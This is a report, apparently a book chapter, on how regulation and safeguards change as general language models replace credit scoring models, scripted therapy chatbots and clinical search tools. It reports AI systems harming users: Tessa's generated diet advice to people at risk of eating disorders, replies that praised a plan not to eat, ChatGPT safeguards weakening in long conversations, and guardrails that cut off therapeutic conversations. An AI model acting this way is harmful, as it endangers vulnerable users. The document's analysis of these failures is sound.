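The duty to give reasons is broader. A lender that refuses an application must send an *adverse action notice*, which either gives the main reasons or tells the applicant how to get them. It isn't enough to write that the applicant's score was too low. With a points-based score, the lender can find the reasons by comparing the applicant's points with the average for all applicants, as in this invented example:

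| | This applicant | Average applicant | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of paying on time | 40 | 75 | 35 |
| Share of credit limits in use | 25 | 55 | 30 |
| Length of credit history | 45 | 50 | 5 |
| Recent applications for credit | 40 | 35 | −5 |
| Total | 150 | 215 | 65 |

The lender requires 180 points, so it refuses the loan. Its reasons are the two largest shortfalls, late payments and heavy use of existing credit. An applicant who disagrees can check the records behind both.

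A general model can write reasons that sound just as specific, but those reasons may not be what produced its decision. The written reasoning of Nvidia's driving model has the same weakness. A bank can avoid the problem by basing the decision on the score and using the general model only to put the reasons into plain English.

The duty to give reasons still stood in 2026. Congress wrote it into the Act itself, so the CFPB can't repeal it. The bureau overhauled Regulation B in April, and the new rule took effect on 21 July. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* lists three major changes, none of which concerns these notices.

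One of the three removed a different safeguard, the "effects test". Under this test, which dated from 1977, a lending policy that treated everyone alike on paper could still be illegal if it shut out far more people from one group without a good enough business reason. The proposal drew about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, by the consumer law group NCLC, links the change to an April 2025 executive order that directed agencies across the government to stop using such tests.

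The effects test would have transferred easily to general models, because an investigator could begin by comparing approval rates between groups without looking inside the model. The CFPB dropped the test for legal and political reasons unrelated to any change in technology.

### The 2011 guidance and effective challenge

Regulation B protects applicants, but a faulty model can also bankrupt the lender. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on that risk. Bankers call it SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in 2017 as *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

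The regulators defined a *model* as a method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". The inputs could include expert opinion, but the output had to be a number. The definition covered credit scoring but not a loan officer's written recommendation. In a footnote, they added that banks should also put more qualitative methods through "a rigorous control process".

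The central idea was *effective challenge*, the critical examination of a model by objective, informed people. They need a reason to look for faults, the skill to find them and enough influence to get the model changed. For a new credit-scoring model, the bank would choose a validator who hadn't built it and had no stake in its success. If the validator found serious faults, the bank was supposed to fix them before using the model, tightly restrict its use or reject it.

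Validation had three parts. One was *conceptual soundness*, for which the validator looked at how the developers chose the variables, whether the data resembled the bank's own customers, and whether a small change in an input caused a suspiciously large change in the score. A validator doing this for the pneumonia models might have noticed the asthma term and asked for an explanation.

*Ongoing monitoring* starts once the bank uses the model. Staff check that the right data still reach it and compare its results with those of other models. They also track overrides, cases where employees ignore the model. If employees keep overruling a credit score and are usually right, the score probably needs rebuilding.

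*Outcomes analysis* compares a model's predictions with what happened. The regulators also wanted banks to do this when they adjusted a model, by running the old and new versions side by side and comparing both with real results. If the new version did no better, it probably needed more work before replacing the old one.

### Testing a forecast of defaults

Suppose a model predicts that 2% of 10,000 loans will default within a year, which is 200 loans. If each loan defaults or not independently of the others, the standard deviation of the total is

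√(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14

If 260 loans default, that is 60 more than expected, or about 4.3 standard deviations (60/14). If the forecast were correct, a total that high would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 such tests.

Loans don't default independently, however, because a recession hits many borrowers at once. If the correlation between any two defaults is only 0.001, the standard deviation rises to

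√(196 × (1 + 9,999 × 0.001)) ≈ 46

and 260 defaults are just 1.3 standard deviations too many. The validator then has to work out whether the model left out something important or the bank had an unusually bad year. If the model still ranks borrowers in the right order, the bank may only need to raise its predictions by about 30%.

The developers predicted 200 defaults, and the bank had 260. Comparing the two numbers can't show what caused the error, but it gives the validator a specific discrepancy to question.

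### A credit memo makes no such prediction

Before a bank makes a large business loan, its staff write a *credit memo*, which summarises the borrower's finances and recommends whether to lend. A general model can draft one from the borrower's accounts and other documents.

Suppose the draft leaves out a lawsuit against the borrower. The draft contains no predicted number to compare with the outcome. If the borrower repays the loan, nobody may ever notice the omission, and if the borrower defaults, the default may have nothing to do with the lawsuit.

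The bank could ask the general model to add a probability of default and test that number in the usual way. This is worth doing, but it leaves the rest of the memo unchecked. Old loans also make a poor test. The FDIC describes *back-testing* as comparing forecasts with outcomes from a period that the developers did not use to build the model. A general model may have learned from news stories which companies later went bankrupt, and the bank often can't find out whether it did. The bank would have to use new loans and wait a year or more for the results, and by then the supplier may have replaced the model.

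A more practical test is to count mistakes in the memos. If specialists compare 300 drafts with the original documents and find no serious errors, the rule of three puts the serious error rate below 1%, with 95% confidence. This is, in effect, outcomes analysis in the form of a domain evaluation. But specialists have to spot omissions as well as errors, much like Canada's weather translators, and the bank has to restart the count with each new version of the model.

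### A supplier's model that the bank can't inspect

Many banks will buy access to a general model instead of building one. The 2011 guidance applied equally to purchased models, and the current text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps that principle. It also acknowledges that a supplier may withhold its code, data and methods.

For a credit score, a bank can partly get around a supplier's secrecy by sending the model thousands of invented applicants, changing one fact at a time and seeing how the score moves. A model that writes credit memos has no short list of inputs to vary, because it draws on hundreds of pages of free text. If the supplier published its training details, as Bloomberg did for BloombergGPT, a validator could better judge whether the data suited the task. But the validator still couldn't tell from those details why the model left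 out a lawsuit. Access to the model's parameters wouldn't help with that either, because they are even harder to interpret than the pneumonia network's weights.

Banks can ask for some protection in the contract, such as advance notice of model changes or the right to stay on one version for a fixed period. Regulators' separate guidance on suppliers runs from planning and background checks to ending the contract, according to a summary by the Consumer Bankers Association, a lobby group (CBA (2025)). Four federal agencies asked for comments on a new version in September 2026 (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026). Such guidance can make a bank choose its supplier more carefully, but it doesn't give the bank's validators a way to inspect the model.

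### What the regulators changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC withdrew the 2011 guidance and replaced it. The Federal Reserve issued the new text as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and the OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC also withdrew its 1997 instructions for examining credit scoring models.

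| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Size of bank | The FDIC generally left out banks with less than $1 billion in assets | Mainly for banks with more than $30 billion |
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods that turn data into estimates | Only complex ones, without simple arithmetic or fixed rules |
| Validation before first use | Expected, unless a lack of data or similar made it unfeasible | Usual, with exceptions such as an urgent business need |
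| Regular review | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Generative AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The guidance kept effective challenge and the three parts of validation for the models it still covers, including neural networks that predict defaults but don't generate text or other content. For models whose theory is hard to assess, the regulators suggested comparing them with other models or using tools that measure which inputs matter most, so a model can be covered even if it is opaque.

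The new guidance isn't binding. The regulators promised that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act if poor control of a model leads to a violation of law or to practices that are unsafe for the bank.

In a footnote, the regulators excluded generative AI and *agentic AI* (systems that take actions such as starting a payment) from the model validation rules, on the grounds that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". They expect each bank to use its own risk management and governance to decide which controls these tools need. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell concludes that excluded tools remain subject to oversight under the expectations that apply to banks in general.

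Guidance that excludes a technology can remove a safeguard even though no one has decided the safeguard is useless. Suppose a bank with $50 billion in assets uses a statistical model, covered by the 2026 guidance, to flag business loans that may go bad. If the bank replaces it with a general model that reads the same accounts and writes a warning, the guidance no longer applies, although the loans and the possible losses are the same.

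It is less clear how much the bank loses in practice, because it could ignore the guidance even for the old model. The main loss is probably inside the bank, where a validator who wanted to delay a risky launch could once cite a standard written by regulators. For a general model, the validator has to rely on the bank's own policy, which the people who want the launch may have helped write.

### Whether the exclusion leaves a gap

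Bankers and commentators read the footnote in two ways. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, argues that it leaves a gap. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks trusted complex models that underestimated how badly different losses could coincide, and too few people challenged the results. Regulators issued the 2011 guidance in response. The article accepts that the guidance's methods suited statistical models better than language models, and that applying them rigidly had slowed sensible uses of AI. It objects that regulators removed the old framework without replacing it. With agents, one system's output can become the next one's input, so a mistake can spread before anyone knows who is responsible for it.

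A second article, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026), defends the regulators. A traditional credit model has set inputs and a documented method, so a bank can test it before use. General models are harder to test because suppliers keep updating them and employees find unplanned uses for them. The article therefore calls full validation in advance "nearly impossible" and argues that any fixed framework would soon be out of date. It adds that criminals can use AI to find weaknesses in a bank's software without validating it first, so a bank that can't approve defensive tools in time may be less safe.

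These are good reasons not to set a fixed list of tests, but weaker reasons to leave generative AI out altogether. The 2011 guidance already covered models that a bank couldn't validate before use. The bank was to record this, warn the people who relied on the model and add other controls. Effective challenge doesn't depend on a particular technology either. A bank can list its AI tools, put a named person in charge of each one and let an independent colleague stop a launch, whichever model it uses. In October 2025 the CBA still considered the 2011 guidance an effective foundation for banks that were adopting AI, though it wanted clarifications.

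The defenders are right that if examiners had demanded a back-test of every credit memo, banks might have given up useful tools or invented meaningless numbers to satisfy them. But regulators could have prevented this by stating that validation need not produce a default forecast.

Canada's bank regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, took roughly that route. Its Guideline E-23, published in September 2025, expressly includes AI and machine learning methods in its definition of a model. The output can be any kind of result, so a system that drafts text can qualify. Institutions are to match their controls to the risk of each model, and the regulator gave them until May 2027 to prepare. It is too early to tell whether Canadian banks will make fewer mistakes as a result, but the guideline weakens the claim that the technology moves too fast for any general framework.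 (The consultancy behind CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) describes approaches in different countries as increasingly divergent.)

### Examiners start to fill in the blanks

In April 2026 the three US agencies said they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI. The request would let banks and the public comment before the agencies decided on further steps. In July CRA still described it as planned, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December.

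Meanwhile, examiners began asking banks about AI directly. According to The Financial Express's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026), examiners wanted to understand how banks were using it and were not yet telling them what to do. By October their questions had become more specific. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that the questions included whether banks used Chinese-developed technology and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems.

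State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, moved towards a common approach in September, when their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk levels that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). A group of state attorneys general went further and pressed Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal exclusion (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). But Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argued that examiners already had some of the tools they needed.

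On 4 November the OCC published its own framework for examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is a new official name for AI, taken from an executive order, and doesn't mean the systems are smarter than people. The OCC aimed the framework mainly at generative and agentic AI, which it had left out in April. The framework's sixteen topics include a defined purpose for each system, human approval, testing, suppliers and independent challenge.

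Much of the old safeguard is therefore back, but as questions an examiner may ask. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework sets no requirements or supervisory expectations for banks. The framework treats some principles of model validation as potentially "instructive" and leaves room to adapt them to systems that change often or give varying answers. It covers only banks that the OCC supervises.

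The framework bases the strength of controls on the possible consequences of a failure, not on how advanced the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. That is sensible for most drafting, but a credit memo is also an internal draft. If a loan committee relies on a memo that omits a lawsuit, the bank could lose far more than from one mistaken payment. An examiner would therefore have to ask who reads the draft and what they use it to decide.

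## Mental health chatbots: Woebot, Tessa and ChatGPT

A mental health chatbot's replies go straight to the user, so nobody else can catch a harmful one first. Developers of the early therapy bots dealt with this by writing the replies in advance.

### Woebot's written dialogue

Woebot launched on Facebook Messenger in 2017. It taught techniques from *cognitive behavioural therapy* (CBT), in which people learn to notice and question distorted thoughts. Each conversation began with questions about what the user was doing and how they felt, then followed a decision tree, a branching script. Users could pick a suggested answer or type their own. Software interpreted typed answers to choose the next branch, but people had written all the replies in advance, including those for users who said they felt lonely.

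Writers drafted the questions and answers and revised them in weekly video meetings, according to CBS News' *Can AI help fill the therapist shortage?* Clinicians worked with them on the content. As with MYCIN's rules, an expert could read and correct the material before it reached a patient.

In the first trial, *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults*, Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017) recruited 70 people aged 18 to 28 through a university's social media and randomly assigned them to Woebot or an e-book on depression. Higher scores mean worse symptoms.

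| | Woebot | E-book |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 36 |
| Dropped out before the second questionnaire | 9% | 31% |
| Depression after two to three weeks (scale 0–27) | 11.1 | 13.7 |
| Anxiety after two to three weeks (scale 0–21) | 17.4 | 16.8 |

The difference in depression was statistically significant, at 0.44 standard deviations, though both groups' averages were still in the moderate range. Anxiety did not differ significantly. Participants knew which treatment they had, far more people dropped out of the e-book group, and one of the researchers, Alison Darcy, was Woebot's founder. The review *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* describes a later trial in which four weeks of Woebot reduced depression no less than a standard CBT group led by a clinician. Trials of this size can show that a program helps on average, but they are too small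 to show how it handles rare emergencies.

### Missed crises and false alarms

Woebot had a separate safeguard for emergencies. *A Relational Agent Intervention for Adolescents Seeking Mental Health Treatment* describes a version for teenagers in which software checked users' messages against a list of words and phrases that people might use in a crisis. If it found a match, Woebot reminded the user that it was not a crisis service and offered helpline numbers. According to Woebot Health (2024), no employee read users' messages as they arrived.

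A CBS reporter tested Woebot's crisis detection by typing that there was nothing to be done now, followed by a proverb with "jump that bridge" in place of "cross that bridge". Woebot offered helplines, but it didn't when the reporter typed only the altered proverb. From the text alone, which was all Woebot had, the first result could be a false alarm over a garbled proverb or a sensible precaution, and the second could be a missed warning.

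Some errors were much worse. *Is the Automation of Digital Mental Health Ethical?* recounts that in 2018 the BBC showed Woebot answering a message about the sexual abuse of a 12-year-old by praising how much the child cared about connection. The reply was harmless in the context it was written for. Writing replies in advance controls what the bot can say, but the software can still choose the wrong one.

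False alarms are a minor problem when the only result is an optional list of phone numbers, but a bigger one when a person has to respond. For a hospital trial with teenagers, Woebot's developers added alerts to clinicians who were on call day and night. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* reports a two-week pilot of a newer bot in which 8% of participants set off an alert. A clinician read all ten conversations within two hours and found nobody at acute risk.

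### Tessa's script

Tessa was a scripted chatbot for women at risk of an eating disorder. Researchers based it on an established prevention programme and divided the material into eight conversations on subjects such as media images, exercise and critical comments. X2AI, a mental health chatbot company later called Cass, ran the software.

*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) reports that even Tessa's expert-written script needed a lot of correction. The researchers reviewed conversations with 2,409 users, who had sent 52,129 comments. When Tessa asked for a small healthy eating goal, one user typed "Don't eat", and Tessa praised the user's hard work. The team replaced the praise with neutral thanks, which still did not address the user's plan to stop eating.

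Tessa also raised false crisis alarms. One user wrote that she was "only hurting" herself by having negative conversations about her body. This triggered questions about suicide, and the exchange looped until she left and did not come back. The researchers kept the crisis detector on anyway because it might identify someone in real danger.

They read the transcripts every month, which took at most 60 hours over six months. From 10 March 2020, after many corrections, they found only a few minor errors in 26,305 lines of user comments. This was good evidence that the revised script worked as intended, as long as it stayed the same.

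Tessa was also tested in a randomized trial, reported in *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021). The 700 participants, all women at high risk of an eating disorder, either used the chatbot or went on a waiting list. After six months, concerns about weight and shape had fallen 0.19 standard deviations further in the chatbot group. That group's odds of staying free of a clinical eating disorder were 2.13 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 3.59).

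### What the upgrade removed

In spring 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity that had funded Tessa, was closing its telephone helpline and promoting the chatbot. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had recovered from an eating disorder, asked Tessa how it supported people with such disorders. Its replies included advice to lose one to two pounds a week, eat at most 2,000 calories a day and run a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. Such advice can worsen an eating disorder. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than a day after Maxwell sent screenshots.

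Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) traces the change to 2022. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said the company added an "enhanced question and answer feature" that year, which used generative AI, and that NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, replied that nobody had told the charity about the change and that the charity would not have agreed to it.

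After the upgrade, Tessa was no longer limited to sentences that people had written in advance. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the original team, said that Tessa had been designed so that it "couldn't go off the rails". If a user asked something the script did not cover, the original bot replied that it had no answer and returned to its programme. This was a little like METEO leaving an unfamiliar sentence untranslated, except that no person took over. With the generative feature, Tessa composed an answer to questions outside the script.

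The earlier evidence about Tessa also no longer applied after the upgrade, because the 700 women in the trial and the users whose transcripts the researchers had read had used a different program with the same name. Chan and colleagues had recommended regular transcript reviews even for a finished bot, because any change can introduce new errors. Cass also had a warning earlier in 2023, when, according to Rauws, NEDA reported another generated answer that broke its guidelines. Rauws said Cass dealt with it right away.

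The script may not have been entirely safe either. In October 2022 another eating disorder specialist received a message urging her to replace "unhealthy" snacks with fruit. Rauws said this text was prewritten, while Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. If Rauws was right, someone had added harmful text to the script without the original team's review. A fixed set of replies protects users only if the right experts control its content.

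*The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* reports that eating disorder chatbots still seem to rely on rules, the older safeguard, probably because of the medical risks and the publicity about Tessa.

### Woebot with generated replies

Woebot's developers tried to rebuild the protection before letting a model write to users. In October 2023 they ran a two-week trial with 160 adults, who used either a scripted Woebot or one with replies from an OpenAI model. Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and User Experience*, describe how each message passed through several checks:

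1. A classifier looked for signs of a crisis. If it found any, the message never went to the model, and the user could open a list of helplines.
2. A second classifier sent off-topic messages back to the exercise.
3. Instructions told the model not to diagnose, give medical advice or use offensive language.
4. Filters checked the reply for harmful content, banned words and the wrong format before the user saw it.

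The company's staff then read all 2,207 generated replies and found no violations of the rules. By the rule of three, that puts the violation rate below about 0.14%. But the replies went to only 81 people, and replies to the same person tend to be similar. If we count people instead of replies, the same rule means that up to 3.7% of users could encounter a violation.

The rules also missed some poor replies. When a user wrote only that they were hungover, the model suggested that this could mean "having a good time and creating memories". The reply passed because it contained no diagnosis, medical advice or offensive content. A therapist reviewing a script would probably have deleted it.

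However, users confirmed that the generated version had correctly summarised their problem 98% of the time, compared with 69% for the scripted version. This also matters for safety, because the worst scripted replies came from misinterpreting what someone had written.

The trial excluded anyone who had attempted suicide in the past year or who currently planned or intended to, so it could not show how the system would handle its most dangerous conversations. Even so, about 25% of the generative group and 17% of the scripted group set off the crisis classifier at least once, though at least some of these were probably false alarms. Woebot Health limited generated replies to studies overseen by an ethics board and kept the public app scripted.

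### Why Woebot closed

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) never cleared Woebot's consumer app as a medical device. According to a case study from the Digital Medicine Society's *Making behavioral health radically accessible*, the agency had not evaluated the company's adult, adolescent or maternal health products. About 1.5 million people had used Woebot by then.

The company did seek authorisation for a separate treatment for postpartum depression, an eight-week programme called WB001. In May 2021 it announced that the FDA had given WB001 a *breakthrough designation*, which offers a maker closer contact with the agency and faster review but is not an approval. Woebot Health stopped a study of WB001 in May 2023, according to a trial registry, which lists the reason only as "Internal company decision".

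Woebot's app shut down on 30 June 2025. *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (Aguilar, 2025), published in the health news outlet STAT, reports that Darcy blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. These had been a problem even before the company considered generative AI. The FDA had also given no guidance on how to test products built on language models, so the company could not tell what evidence would be enough. Darcy kept a team of nine to build something new that would stay outside the FDA's authority.

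This is the founder's account, and the company, which had raised more than $90 million, may have had other business reasons to close. The app had already been on the market for eight years without clearance. The requirements were mainly an obstacle to selling a product as a treatment, and they did not stop people from bringing the same problems to a general chatbot.

### People in crisis on ChatGPT

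OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) reported that this came to over a million people a week. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, with some overlap between the groups.

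These figures depend on software that detects rare events, and OpenAI warned that they could change a lot as its methods improve. A worked example shows the difficulty. Suppose a detector catches 90% of users at risk and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Out of 100,000 users, 150 are at risk (0.15%):

- it correctly flags 150 × 0.90 = 135 and misses 15
- it wrongly flags 99,850 × 0.01 ≈ 999

Only about 12% of its alarms are real (135 of 1,134). A stricter detector that wrongly flags 0.1% and catches 60% would raise that share to 47%, but it would miss 60 people instead of 15. Offering a helpline number to 999 people by mistake does little harm, but sending someone to their homes would do more.

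The best-known lawsuit over a death concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT for months. His final chats included discussion of a plan to die. His parents are suing OpenAI for wrongful death and argue that ChatGPT's design fosters psychological dependency, according to Safe In Our World's *Dangers of AI to our mental health*. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also warned the company.

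OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards could break down in long conversations, and that its filters sometimes let harmful content through because they rated it as less serious than it was. Woebot's script prevented the first failure. Its sessions lasted from about 90 seconds to 10 minutes and followed the same conversation tree on every visit, so a user could not gradually lead the bot into new behaviour. Probably nobody thought of the short sessions as a safeguard until people began talking to general models for months.

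### The retraining with clinicians

In September 2025 OpenAI began to route some conversations that showed acute distress to slower *reasoning models*. These models work through a problem before answering, and OpenAI says they follow safety guidelines more consistently. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) covered the plan. In October OpenAI said it had retrained ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners. The clinicians wrote ideal responses, rated the model's answers and advised on how it should behave.

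OpenAI tested the new model on conversations chosen to be difficult. The first two score columns show how often an automated grader found that answers met the company's standards. The last column shows how clinicians rated the new model against an older one, GPT-4o.

| Type of conversation | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5, October 2025 | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% |
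| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% | 97% | 42% |

OpenAI used the same detailed descriptions of good behaviour to teach the model and to track its performance, so the automated scores partly measure how well the model learned those descriptions. The clinicians' ratings are a better check, though the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

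OpenAI estimated that answers falling short of its standards had become 65% less common in real conversations about suicide and self-harm, but it didn't publish the failure rate. A 65% fall could take the rate from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%. With a million people a week having these conversations, 70,000 of them would get a poor answer in the first case and 7,000 in the second.

A later OpenAI post describes *safety summaries*, which are meant to help ChatGPT recognise risks that only become clear from warning signs spread across many messages. OpenAI at first limited them to self-harm and harm to others.

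### Whether this rebuilt what the scripted bots had

The retraining brought clinicians' knowledge back, but in a weaker form. Woebot's clinicians helped write the sentences that users received, whereas ChatGPT's clinicians supplied examples and ratings. The model still composes each answer itself, so no one can read all its possible replies in advance.

ChatGPT probably understands users better than the scripted bots do, because a model that takes in a whole conversation is more likely to distinguish "hurting myself" in Tessa's exercise from a statement about self-harm. Woebot's own trial suggests the same. In a crisis, a scripted bot may misread people and send them a sentence meant for someone else, while a general model usually understands them but could write almost anything.

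Independent tests have not settled whether specialist or general chatbots are safer. *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* reviews 27 studies, 21 of which reported inadequate crisis detection. That figure is a count of studies that raised the problem, not a failure rate. One study found that answers about suicide had improved over time but still had critical gaps at higher levels of risk. Another found that some guardrails harmed users by ending therapeutic conversations at critical moments. Such guardrails are easy to program and look cautious in a test.

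Scienceline's *Chatbots created for mental health support are struggling to respond* (2026) reported on a test in which researchers sent suicidal messages to 29 chatbots. Five were general models, including ChatGPT and Gemini, and 24 were intended for mental health care. The specialist bots fell short too, so a chatbot built for mental health care won't necessarily respond adequately. The researchers published their test in August 2025, two months before OpenAI announced its retraining, so it can't show whether that retraining worked. Independent tests will often be out of date in this way, because a company can change its model faster than researchers can test it and publish.

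Slingshot, a specialist developer that makes a generative therapy bot called Ash, examined 20,000 real conversations. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026) reports that a language model marked 800 of them as high risk, of which Ash's own crisis classifier had caught 456. Clinicians reviewed the rest and found 80 more high-risk conversations. Ash had given an appropriate crisis response in 77 of these, but not in the other three.

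MindSite News gives the failure rate as 0.38% (3 out of 800), but 264 of the 800 conversations were apparently false alarms, so the rate among those that were high risk is at least 0.56% (3/536). The classifier alone missed about 15% of these high-risk conversations (80/536), but the second layer, the generative model's own training, made up for nearly all of the misses. A scripted bot has no second layer, so if its detector misses a warning, the script continues. However, Slingshot ran this study itself, and the count omits any risky conversation that the marking model overlooked.

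Woebot and ChatGPT both rely on giving people a helpline number, and tests usually count that as a safe response. MindSite News notes that there is little evidence this works. In the only study of uptake it cites, about a third of users said they would follow through. A chatbot can therefore get a perfect score on a domain evaluation that checks whether a number appeared, without any evidence that anyone got help. This safeguard survived the move to general models almost unchanged, but nobody had established beforehand how well it worked.

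### Therabot and the FDA's advisers

A controlled trial can measure whether a chatbot's users get better, as well as whether its replies contain the right words. Therabot, a generative chatbot that Dartmouth researchers built for therapy, had such a trial in 2025. After eight weeks, its users had meaningfully milder symptoms than people who had not used it, and they rated it similar to a therapist, according to the summary in Information for Practice's *Regulators struggle to keep up with the fast-moving and complicated landscape*.

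A person monitored every interaction and stepped in if a reply was harmful or not based on evidence. According to CrisisTalk, Therabot also had three built-in guardrails for high-risk chats, and users could keep talking to it for help during a crisis. The trial is therefore good evidence for Therabot with human monitors but much weaker evidence for the bot alone. A company that wanted to serve a million people would find the monitors the hardest part to keep.

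Such close observation is unusual. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* found only two studies with a formal process for recording harmful events, one of them Woebot's. No study defined what would count as a harmful event.

On 6 November 2025 the FDA asked a committee of outside advisers what it should require of a product like this. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes a hypothetical prescription device, built on a language model, that treats adults with depression who are not in therapy. The advisers' suggestions included:

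- a full examination by a health professional before the prescription, and a plan for what to do if symptoms get worse
- a single button that connects the patient to more support, such as emergency services
- trials that count missed cases and harmful events, with patients who resemble real users
- monitoring after sale, including whether the device drifts away from its intended use
- a label that states who the device is for, how its makers tested it and that it isn't a human therapist

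The committee also doubted that waiting lists were ideal comparisons for such trials. People on a waiting list get nothing, so almost any attention may look effective. Tessa's trial used a waiting list, while Woebot's first trial gave its comparison group something to read.

The advisers were more comfortable with devices treating mild symptoms than moderate or severe depression. They wanted more evidence before a device diagnosed people without a professional, and they wanted devices for children to be developed separately for each age group. Several members also thought the label should include information about the underlying general model. That would help doctors notice when a supplier had replaced the model tested in the trial, which is the kind of change NEDA says it never heard about.

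The advice doesn't bind the FDA, which revisited devices built on general models in a 2026 discussion paper. All of this assumes that the maker declares its product a treatment. Some makers have decided not to try. In late 2025 Joe Braidwood shut down Yara AI, a chatbot trained with the insights of mental health experts, and said AI becomes "dangerous" when someone in crisis reaches out (Behavioral Health Business' *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* (2025)).

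### State laws

Before the federal government acted, Illinois and Nevada banned the use of AI to treat mental health in 2025, and Utah required therapy chatbots to protect health information and disclose that they aren't human, according to Shastri's (2025) Associated Press report, *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda*. Users of the panda app treat it as a therapist, although its makers did not design it to prevent suicide.

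This kind of ban is easy to apply to a product like Woebot, because its maker says what it is for. Many of the new state laws don't cover general chatbots, which companies don't market as therapy. An Illinois resident who loses access to a therapy bot can still type the same message into ChatGPT.

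## Medical question answering: clinical tools against general models

Many doctors look up clinical questions in tools made for clinicians, such as OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, and many ask general models such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. If the general models give better answers, doctors may abandon the clinical tools and lose the safeguards in them.

### What a clinical tool adds to a language model

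Both products are built on a language model. OpenEvidence uses *retrieval-augmented generation* on curated sources, according to *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a review of early tests. When a doctor asks a question, the software searches a library of medical literature and gives the most relevant passages to the model, which writes an answer from them and cites them.

The curated library keeps unreliable websites out of the answer, and the citations let a doctor check a claim against its source. A clinical tool can also refuse a question, much as METEO passed unfamiliar sentences to a translator. The library and the citations are outside the model, so a company can keep them when it installs a newer one. General models can also search and cite sources, but they usually draw on the open web.

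Citations protect better against false statements than against omissions. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows two answers to a question about which laboratory tests patients need every year after weight-loss surgery, only one of which mentions vitamin A. A doctor could check every source behind the other answer, find them all correct and still not learn about vitamin A.

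### The comparison in *Nature Medicine*

In June 2026 Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, led from the New York hospital system NYU Langone, published *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, which compares the two clinical tools with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The journal's *Peer Review File* (2026) contains the reviewers' reports, the team's replies and many details of the method.

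The first of the study's three stages used 500 MedQA questions, which are in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Gemini scored highest, at 97.4%, and all three general models beat OpenEvidence (89.6%) and UpToDate (88.4%), according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*.

The second stage used 500 prompts from HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025. Doctors wrote a list of criteria for each conversation and gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for harmful or unhelpful content. A language model marks which criteria an answer meets. The score is the points earned divided by the total positive points available.

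In an invented example, a user describes crushing chest pain. An answer earns 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 6 for explaining the likely causes and 4 for asking about current medicines, and loses 8 for suggesting that the user drive to hospital alone.

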